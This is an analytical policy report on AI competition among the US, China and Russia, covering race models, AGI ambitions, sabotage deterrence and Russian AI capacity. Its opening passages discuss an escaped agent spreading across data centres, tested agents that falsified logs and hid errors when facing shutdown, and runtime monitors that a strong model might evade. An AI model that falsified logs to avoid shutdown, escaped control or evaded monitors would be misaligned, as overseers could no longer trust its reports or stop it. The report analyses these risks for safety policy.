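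In practice, the agent would run out of suitable computers, because each copy of a large model needs several advanced chips and China is short of them. The owners of those machines would also notice that somebody was using them. A slow takeover of a few data centres is therefore more plausible than a rapid spread of copies, and would give officials somewhat more time.

The Chinese state is also exceptionally able to cut connections. After riots in 2009, it cut off nearly all internet access in Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, for about ten months. Few democracies could do that. A similar shutdown would help against an agent spreading within China, but much less if the agent had already rented machines abroad. Officials would also have to accept the economic damage of cutting off a major data centre because of a danger they couldn't yet see.

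The most applicable lesson from Chernobyl is that officials may rightly order a shutdown and find that the stop button fails because of a fault the developers knew about but had not disclosed. Chinese researchers have found signs of this problem in AI. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten frontier models as agents. Some falsified logs and hid errors when facing a possible shutdown, which would mislead an investigator who relied on those logs.

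Aviation's lessons apply less well to AI. Its regulators learned from thousands of flights a day by aircraft whose design changed little in a decade, and they could take years to write a rule, whereas new frontier models appear every few months. But airlines report near misses, a practice AI developers could adopt immediately.

Part of the response will have to be automatic. Researchers at Tianjin University built a system called AIR that monitors an agent as it works, contains a failure and writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. According to AI Safety in China, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in their tests. A strong model trying to evade such a system would be a harder test than an ordinary failure.

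Foreign governments may also notice a problem first, as Sweden did with Chernobyl in 1986. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China warn each other of AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By November, the two countries were moving ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel (Brookings, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). A warning from Washington could reach China's leaders without passing through a company or city government that wanted to hide the problem.

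The Chinese state is therefore probably better at stopping a dangerous system than at noticing one, and being good at stopping systems can't fully make up for being bad at noticing them. In an invented example, a government that notices 60% of dangerous systems in time and stops 90% of those fails in 46% of cases, while one that notices 85% and stops only 70% of those fails in about 40%. China could improve its odds most easily by requiring reports on models that companies use internally, and by letting engineers send them straight to a national agency without fear of punishment. The history of Wuhan's reporting system suggests that protecting the engineers would be the harder part.

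## Whether competition pushes governments and companies to take risks

A government or company that notices a system is dangerous may still keep developing it if it expects a rival to build one anyway. Game theory shows how this can happen, and American and Chinese leaders cite each other's country when they refuse to slow down. There is much less evidence that China is racing specifically towards superintelligence.

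### A model of two racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

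| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its system works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's system works | 1 − e |
| The winner's system causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win with a system that works with probability s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader's system works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. Overtaking therefore pays when

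s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't make it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. That level is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up then gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from holding back, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up would get 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from holding back, so it would overtake. Once enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

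Because safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity between competitors, doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. A policy that increases both by half leaves safety unchanged. American chip controls may have this effect, since they slow Chinese developers but also anger the Chinese government.

In this model, only the winner's system can fail, because the model leaves out whatever the loser was building. Applied to 2026, it predicts a disaster caused by an American system, with China contributing mainly by making American developers hurry.

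The more common worry is that the country behind will be the reckless one. This fits another version of the model, in which each team knows only its own ability. Two bitter rivals then each choose a safety level of half their ability, so a team with ability 0.8 chooses 0.4 and one with ability 0.6 chooses 0.3. The weaker team loses, but if it finished its system anyway, that system would be the more dangerous of the two. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this worry, though players in a game have much less at stake than a government.

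Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams, if differences in ability can be as large as the whole cost of complete safety:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 67% | 56% |
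| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

Extra competitors usually make things worse. With five bitter rivals who know each other's abilities, the risk rises from 67% to 83%.

Both teams could gain from agreeing to be safe, but only if they sign early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in this model. For two bitter rivals, the payoff is 1/6 if they race knowing each other's abilities and 1/2 if both commit to complete safety before they learn who is ahead. Once they know, the runner-up gets nothing whether or not it signs, so it has no reason to sign unless the leader offers it a share of the gains.

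### Where the model does not fit the United States and China

| What the model assumes | What differs in practice |
|---|---|
| One race with one finish | Companies release new models every few months and can learn from accidents |
| Each team is a single decision-maker | Companies also compete within each country, and governments only partly control them |
| Every gain in safety costs the same amount of speed | Some precautions are cheap, while a long pause is expensive |
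| The teams know how far apart they are | Developers have models that they have not released |
| Only the winner's system can fail | Chinese and American systems have both already got past barriers |
| Everyone knows how likely a disaster is | Leaders disagree about whether the danger is real |

The political argument probably depends most on its assumption about how much safety work slows AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that it is unclear whether it helps or hurts the American position. A rough calculation supports this for ordinary precautions. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for small changes, a company that moved 10% of its research compute to safety would slow its research by about 5%, or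 just under three weeks a year. That is small compared with a lead of four to eight months.

However, a company that stopped for six months might lose its whole lead, and the precautions needed for more dangerous systems may cost much more than today's tests.

Competition is only one reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest to be first from two other causes: impatience for the benefits, and the fact that much of the harm would fall on other people. If China stopped developing AI, American companies would still have both reasons to rush, and they would still be competing with each other.

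### When rivals can watch each other and respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no single finish line. Two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

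If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

As an invented example, suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race. Safety research moves at 60% of racing speed, so profits grow by 12% a year if the firms keep pace with it. In Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better by racing unless the risk of disaster is at least 20 − 12 = 8% a year. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore accept a 5% annual chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

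Information has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes the leader to take more risks. The United States and China will make many decisions over several years, which is closer to the first model, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries. Openness about unreleased models would therefore probably help more than it hurt.

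Even in the cooperative outcome, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader stops at some point and waits. So if Chinese developers speed up while they are behind, that does not prove restraint is impossible. Their behavior after catching up would be a better test.

### Whether China is racing towards AGI

In March 2026, China's new five-year plan included an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which was the safer translation when officials used the term in 2017. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it no longer is, because the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. Qian also points out that Zheng Nanning, an engineering professor, briefed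 Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng's idea of AGI is a machine that can cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data.

Several Chinese companies are more explicit than the government. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Wu expects AI to improve itself by building its own training infrastructure and upgrading its own design as it gains experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, describes a similar process, in which a model acts in the world and changes itself based on the results.

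Tencent's position is less clear. It has invested heavily in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, and it hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as a principal researcher. In January 2026, Yao spoke alongside the founders of Z.ai and Moonshot at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

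Some Chinese organisations already do work that resembles recursive self-improvement, though they don't use the term. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither result shows that AI is running the research, since people may still choose the experiments. Most of the new designs may also be useless. But Qian is right that a company can automate its programming without believing in an intelligence explosion.

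Most of the evidence against a Chinese race to AGI comes from what the government wants AI for. AGI does not appear in the five-year plan's summary, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 prioritizes concrete targets for putting AI to use. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, considers delivering AI to everyone more important than chasing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says much the same, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that he expects a surplus of computing power rather than a shortage. A country that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything probably wouldn't expect to have more computing power than it could use.

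Many Chinese researchers also expect AI to improve itself much more slowly than Americans expect. Leading American developers expect AI to speed up AI research mainly by writing code, which could happen within months. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the heads of two major Chinese laboratories think AI will need to learn through robots and other contact with the physical world. Robots can't run experiments as fast as software can, so an intelligence explosion of this kind would give people more time to notice a problem.

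The chip shortage may partly explain this slower picture. Qian suggests that companies with too few chips have a strong incentive to favour theories in which chips are not decisive. If so, their views could change quickly once they had more chips. Similarly, American companies have plenty of chips and favour a theory in which chips matter most.

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will transform everything. That seems right for the government, but the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are trying to build AGI. Better evidence of a national race would be a decision to move scarce chips from ordinary businesses to one or two laboratories, or to stop publishing the best models. Graylin and colleagues mention public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, although Chinese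 laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to close them.

### How each side uses the other as a reason not to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to "pace the frontier", by which he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

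Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), but conceded that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

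President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States leads China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be some guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. Two days later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China.

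The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase everyone's risk of losing control of AI.

Another article in the newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted experts who thought Amodei and Johnson shared the aim of keeping China behind. The experts overlooked that Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Johnson did not. But their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to accept both a slower race and what looked like permanent second place in it. The newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added that the American companies calling for restraint were still expanding their computing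 power and preparing new models.

Eric Xu of Huawei argued on 17 September that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not, and that the Chinese might have to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). Xu also called for balancing development with managing risk, which some headlines left out.

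Part of this is sensible, because researchers can't study a behaviour that their models don't yet show. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) noted that Qian made a similar point about what researchers can see. But this doesn't mean that China should hurry, because closing the gap sooner would take away some of the time that Chinese developers' lag gives them to prepare. They have also had their own warnings, from Kimi K3 and ROME. And Huawei sells the chips that a faster pace would require.

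Chinese experts were still refusing to slow down in December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and that regulation should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. China does accept some safety rules. Reuters reported in September that it was drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents.

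Politicians and executives on both sides might want to move fast even without a rival and mention the rival as an excuse, so their statements are weak evidence that competition causes their decisions. The developers' own safety policies are better evidence, since some American companies have made a promise to pause conditional on what their competitors do, including other American companies.

### Whether the United States has to win because China would be reckless

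Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes superintelligence as the most powerful weapon people will ever build and warns that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world. He also argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because both sides would abandon caution in a close race, while a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in developing AI.

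The race model supports the argument about time, since a larger lead (Δ) allows a higher level of safety (s). But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. A company with a six-month lead could take three months to test a dangerous system and still finish first. Trump treated the American lead as something to protect, which would mean never using it this way. Amodei's proposal is more consistent with Aschenbrenner's reasoning, because it is meant to widen the lead and use the time.

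Some evidence supports the claim that China would be especially reckless. Chinese developers publish less about dangerous capabilities, and Chinese officials have hidden disasters before. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has warned that if China came late to AGI, it might take greater risks to catch up. But the most serious known incidents have been American, and the Chinese government can stop a company faster than the American government can. This evidence doesn't show whether an equally capable Chinese industry would be safer or more dangerous than the American one.

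Much of Aschenbrenner's case is about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. That risk of misuse is a serious reason to want China not to win, but the winner's form of government makes little difference if nobody can control the system.

### Whether American rhetoric created the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who worked with Zeng Yi on the World Internet Conference reports, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American technology leaders and politicians had promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that China was taking part. Both governments may start such a race if they come to believe it is already under way.

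American talk of an AI race is common. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI report, treats this as part of a growing demand for government involvement. China's five-year plan mentioned AGI about 16 months after the recommendation. The order of events fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but Chinese leaders could also have become interested in AGI simply because they saw what ChatGPT and DeepSeek could do.

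Other events fit the argument less well. China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, and a Politburo meeting in April 2023 called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, well before the commission's report. DeepSeek made AGI its aim when it was founded that year. So American rhetoric did not create China's ambition to lead the AI industry, though it may be turning that ambition into a fear of losing a war.

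Rhetoric can still make a race more dangerous by persuading each side that the other's success would be a catastrophe, which raises e in the model. American politicians could change their rhetoric with almost no effort, whereas widening a lead in chips takes years.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a government racing to superintelligence for its own security would end up less secure, because the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival that saw itself losing might attack to stop it from being built. The owner might also be unable to control a system that powerful. If the owner did control it, whoever was in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

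*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how racing could lead to loss of control. A race would leave less time to solve the technical problem, divert money and people from safety research, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate, and encourage secrecy. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought falling behind would be worse.

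A supporter of racing can reject the argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but would then have much less reason to race. An objection that is harder to answer is that two governments might both see that racing is bad for them and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop. Katzke and Futerman reply that stopping is each government's best choice as long as it expects the other to stop, so the governments need to build trust rather than overcome a conflict of interest.

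Whether that is true depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. The race experiment's payoffs show this well. A player who develops AI unsafely loses everything with some probability, and otherwise earns more than a safe player:

| What the two players do | Payoff if the risk is 30% | Payoff if the risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both are unsafe | 47.6 each | 27.2 each |
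| One is unsafe: payoff to the unsafe player | 85.1 | 48.6 |
| One is unsafe: payoff to the safe player | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If being unsafe carries a 30% risk of disaster, each player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both were safe. At 60%, a player who trusts the other to be safe does better by being safe too. The threshold is 51.5%, but it depends on the game's invented prizes. The game also assumes that one player's disaster doesn't hurt the other. If it did, safety would be more attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

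Katzke and Futerman are therefore right about governments that take the danger seriously. But Trump said in September that the things people were warning about would not happen, and Xu said that Chinese developers could not yet feel the risks. A government that puts the risk at 1% will mainly see the advantages of racing. Convincing demonstrations of the danger might do more than promises to discourage racing, especially if both governments could repeat the tests themselves.

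### Whether threats of sabotage would keep both sides in check

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state came close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate its rivals, those rivals could spy on the project, interfere with it secretly, launch cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centres. They argued that no state would try to build one if it expected this response.

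Eric Schmidt and his co-authors object that an American Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", as quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that a country about to be overtaken might consider preventive action, including war.

The threat is plausible because large data centres are expensive, easy to see from space and hard to defend. It could also work without trust, which the United States and China lack. But a state has to know when its rival is getting close. Researchers monitored nuclear arsenals by counting missiles, but an AI project can advance through a better training method, which satellites can't detect. Kaplan's figures suggest that a company can train some advanced models on a fairly modest number of chips, so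 there may be no single obvious target.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. AI improves in many small steps, and perhaps none of them would look worth a war between nuclear powers. A state that attacks too early starts a conflict over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late. Each side would also have a reason to hide its research and spread it over many sites, making it harder for its own inspectors to supervise.

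Clear agreements about which projects count as threatening, with some way to check compliance, would reduce these problems. Even then, this kind of deterrence would work only on decisions. It might stop a president from ordering a rush to superintelligence, but it would do little about a company's agent that escaped during a routine test, before either government knew it existed.

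## Russia's models, chips and researchers

Russia's own models are probably a year or two behind the American frontier, although nobody has measured the lag properly, and most of them were developed from Chinese models. Sergey Boyarsky, who heads a committee of the Russian parliament, said in July 2026 that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race, but there is little support for including Russia. Russia could still run a powerful model that it didn't build.

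### Which models are Russian

A developer can save most of the work of training a model from scratch by starting with an existing model's weights and training them further. The online bank T-Bank says this cuts costs by up to 90%, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 | Sber, the largest bank, controlled by the state | Trained from scratch, with design ideas from DeepSeek |
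| Alice AI | Yandex, the main search company | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | A Qwen model |

Most of this table comes from tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, as summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex writes in its documentation that Alice AI began with Qwen's weights, which shortened a full training cycle about tenfold. Respublica reports that Yandex nevertheless denied accusations of relying on a Chinese model. The dispute may be partly about definitions, since a company may regard a model as its own after training borrowed weights for long enough.

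GigaChat's origins are also disputed. The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that an earlier version, GigaChat MAX, was based on DeepSeek's code, and The Russia Program says Sber's models are reportedly adaptations of Chinese ones. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev, Leleytner et al., 2025), a paper by Sber's developers, describes the models as created from scratch. On its page for *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, Sber says DeepSeek V3 inspired the design but Sber trained the model on its own data. Using a published design is very different from copying weights. Sber has also released intermediate versions from GigaChat 4's training, which outsiders can compare with Chinese models, so a false claim about the models' origins would be risky.

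The amount of compute also makes Sber's account believable. GigaChat 4, released on 26 November 2026, has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, according to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, each active parameter needs six arithmetic operations per token, so the first stage of training took roughly

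6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

Running at a third of their theoretical speed, 2,000 of Nvidia's H100s could do this in about three months. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could do it in two days. It takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch therefore looks too pessimistic about Sber. Vedomosti (2026) reports in *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* that experts put the cost of developing Sber's largest model at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or about $50 million to $75 million. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

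Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models processed 54% of the text on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%. If all of Yandex's own models started from Qwen, models built on Chinese weights processed about 89% of the text. On MTS's cloud platform, use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times the total for 2025.

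Other Russians use closed foreign models, often through intermediaries because sanctions make payment difficult. Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said on 2 December 2026 that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models (Meduza, *Ethics abroad, control at home*, 2026). The Moscow Times' Russian service reports in *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026) that the number of grey-market sellers rose from almost none in late 2025 to about 50 in August, with sales of 100 to 150 million roubles a month.

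### How Russian models perform

Novaya Gazeta Europe found that Sber's GigaChat, the most Russian model of the group, performed worse than its rivals and failed rather basic tasks. The summary by bne IntelliNews doesn't include the tasks or the scores, and Sber has since replaced the tested version. In another outside test, which Respublica describes, YandexGPT wrote a version of Tetris that did not run and was clearly weaker at coding than Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

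Sber makes much larger claims for GigaChat 4, saying it can plan a task, carry it out and correct its own mistakes for several hours without help. Sber also says the model's overall score puts it among the leading open models, according to Prime's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026). The detailed results Antipov reports are uneven. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through a command line, GigaChat 4 scored 71.3%, ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 (61.8%), about level with GLM-5.3 (71.7%) and behind the French Mistral 4 Large (77.8%). On HLE, a collection of difficult academic questions, it scored 23.9%, behind DeepSeek 4.1 (43.4%).

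Sber ran all of these comparisons by its own method, and the method greatly affects the scores. Sber's report on GigaChat 4 gives the previous model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, 64.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests how well models fix faults in real software. The older model's own page, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives 42.6%. For the higher score, Sber may have used a version that reasons for longer, or a better program for handling the tools. The 22-point difference between these scores is larger than the 16-point gap between GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4 in Sber's report.

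### Estimating the lag

The most quoted estimate of Russia's lag in AI is three to five years. Sokolov found it in December 2025 on the website of a state AI office affiliated with the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, and cited it in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's *Eurasia Daily Monitor*. An official source has little reason to exaggerate Russia's lag, but Sokolov doesn't report how the estimate was made.

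The estimate makes more sense if it covers the whole industry, including chips and companies' use of AI. It is hard to believe for models alone, because three years before December 2025 OpenAI had only just released the first ChatGPT, and five years before, nothing like it was on sale.

Sber's own figures give a rough alternative estimate of the lag. In July 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across 15 tests and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 61.0. DeepSeek had released V3.2 about seven months earlier, and CAISI found DeepSeek's next model eight months behind the American frontier. Adding these two gaps puts GigaChat 3.5 Ultra about 15 months behind the frontier. Sber chose the tests, several of them in Russian, so the true lag may be longer. GigaChat 4 has probably shortened the lag in coding, but its HLE score suggests that it remains far behind in difficult academic subjects.

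A lag of one to two years is therefore a reasonable guess, though much less certain than the figures for China. CAISI, the British institute and Epoch AI do not seem to have tested Russian models by the methods they use for Chinese ones. The most independent comparison comes from user ratings on the Russian-language version of LM Arena. The best Russian model ranked 25th there in late 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. The ratings show which answers people prefer, and can't be converted into a lag in months.

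In two better-known rankings, Stanford University placed Russia 28th of 36 countries and the British firm Tortoise Media placed it 31st of 83. Both counted factors such as investment, talent and infrastructure, so a country could rank low and still have one very capable model. The Moscow institute Skoltech tested GigaChat on 500 computer-science questions, and its *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model got 76.9% right, earning a grade of "good". The score shows that GigaChat knows the subject but doesn't measure how far it trails the leading models.

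### Chips and electricity

Russia's imports of AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to the Journal's analysis of United Nations trade data. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of them in 2021 and 92% in 2024. If the 84% fall is also measured from 2021, imports from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, and their share rose only because imports from elsewhere nearly stopped. The data omit some shipments through third countries, as the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* points out, so the real fall may be smaller.

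Smugglers cover part of the shortage. The Russian company Delta Computers advertises its Delta Sprut XL server as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov found from the server's data sheet that it takes up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States bans from export to Russia. But Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. It said Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia.

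In May 2026 the state-owned bank Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat, the Atlantic Council reports. It may wait a long time, because Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first and Huawei postponed foreign sales of its AI chips in September.

Russia can't make up the difference with domestic chips. Its factories mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres, according to a Chinese article on Russian AI, Huxiu's *消失的大国：俄罗斯真的在AI时代沉默了吗？* (2026). (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, and Nvidia's suppliers manufacture below 5.) Before 2022, Russian firms designed processors and had TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine, leaving more than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors in Taiwan. The Russia Program says Chinese factories then refused the work for fear of American sanctions. The Russian firm Baikal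 expects to launch its own AI chips in about 2029 or 2030.

Use of AI chips through Russian cloud services nevertheless rose 507% in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). The most common chip among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Sber's recommended set-up for GigaChat 4 has 1,280 gigabytes, the same as 80 A4000s.

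Electricity is also scarce, at least where the developers are. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as one American AI campus near Memphis, and utilities around Moscow refuse to connect new data centres. China, by contrast, has plentiful power to run inefficient chips.

### Money, people and the 2030 targets

Russian companies together budget $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, or 260 to 430 times as much. The American figure covers more than AI hardware, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Private investors won't close the gap, since Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, when OpenAI alone raised over $6 billion.

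Russia also lost many of the people who could have made better use of its resources. Officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, a founder who left for Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers have gone, but this is only her impression. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* quotes a source who knew several people in important jobs on Yandex's language-model team who moved abroad, some to OpenAI. Losing such people does more harm than losing the same number of other IT specialists, because only a few people in any country know how to train a very large model.

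Russia's official targets for 2030 are modest by international standards. Under its national AI strategy, as amended in February 2024, it aims to have at least one exaflop of supercomputing power (10^18 operations a second), up from 0.073 in 2022. That equals about 1,000 H100s at the precision common in AI training, or about 15,000 at the higher precision usual in scientific computing. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Russia also aims to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000.

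Progress towards these targets is hard to judge, but the signs are poor. Huxiu reports that Russia's supercomputers have dropped out of the world's top hundred. The Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers in 2030. Even if universities had met the graduate target every year from 2024, they would have produced only about 108,000 people by 2030, roughly as many as left in 2022. Russian chipmakers aim to produce 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

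### Whether money would be enough

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) thinks Russia would stay behind however much it spent, because of weak property rights, a lack of political competition and courts that cannot restrain the powerful. People have less reason to spend years building a company if somebody with connections can take it once it succeeds. Kiselev says this happened in Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them. The historian Loren Graham told a Russian audience in 2016 that their country developed new technologies but failed to commercialise them.

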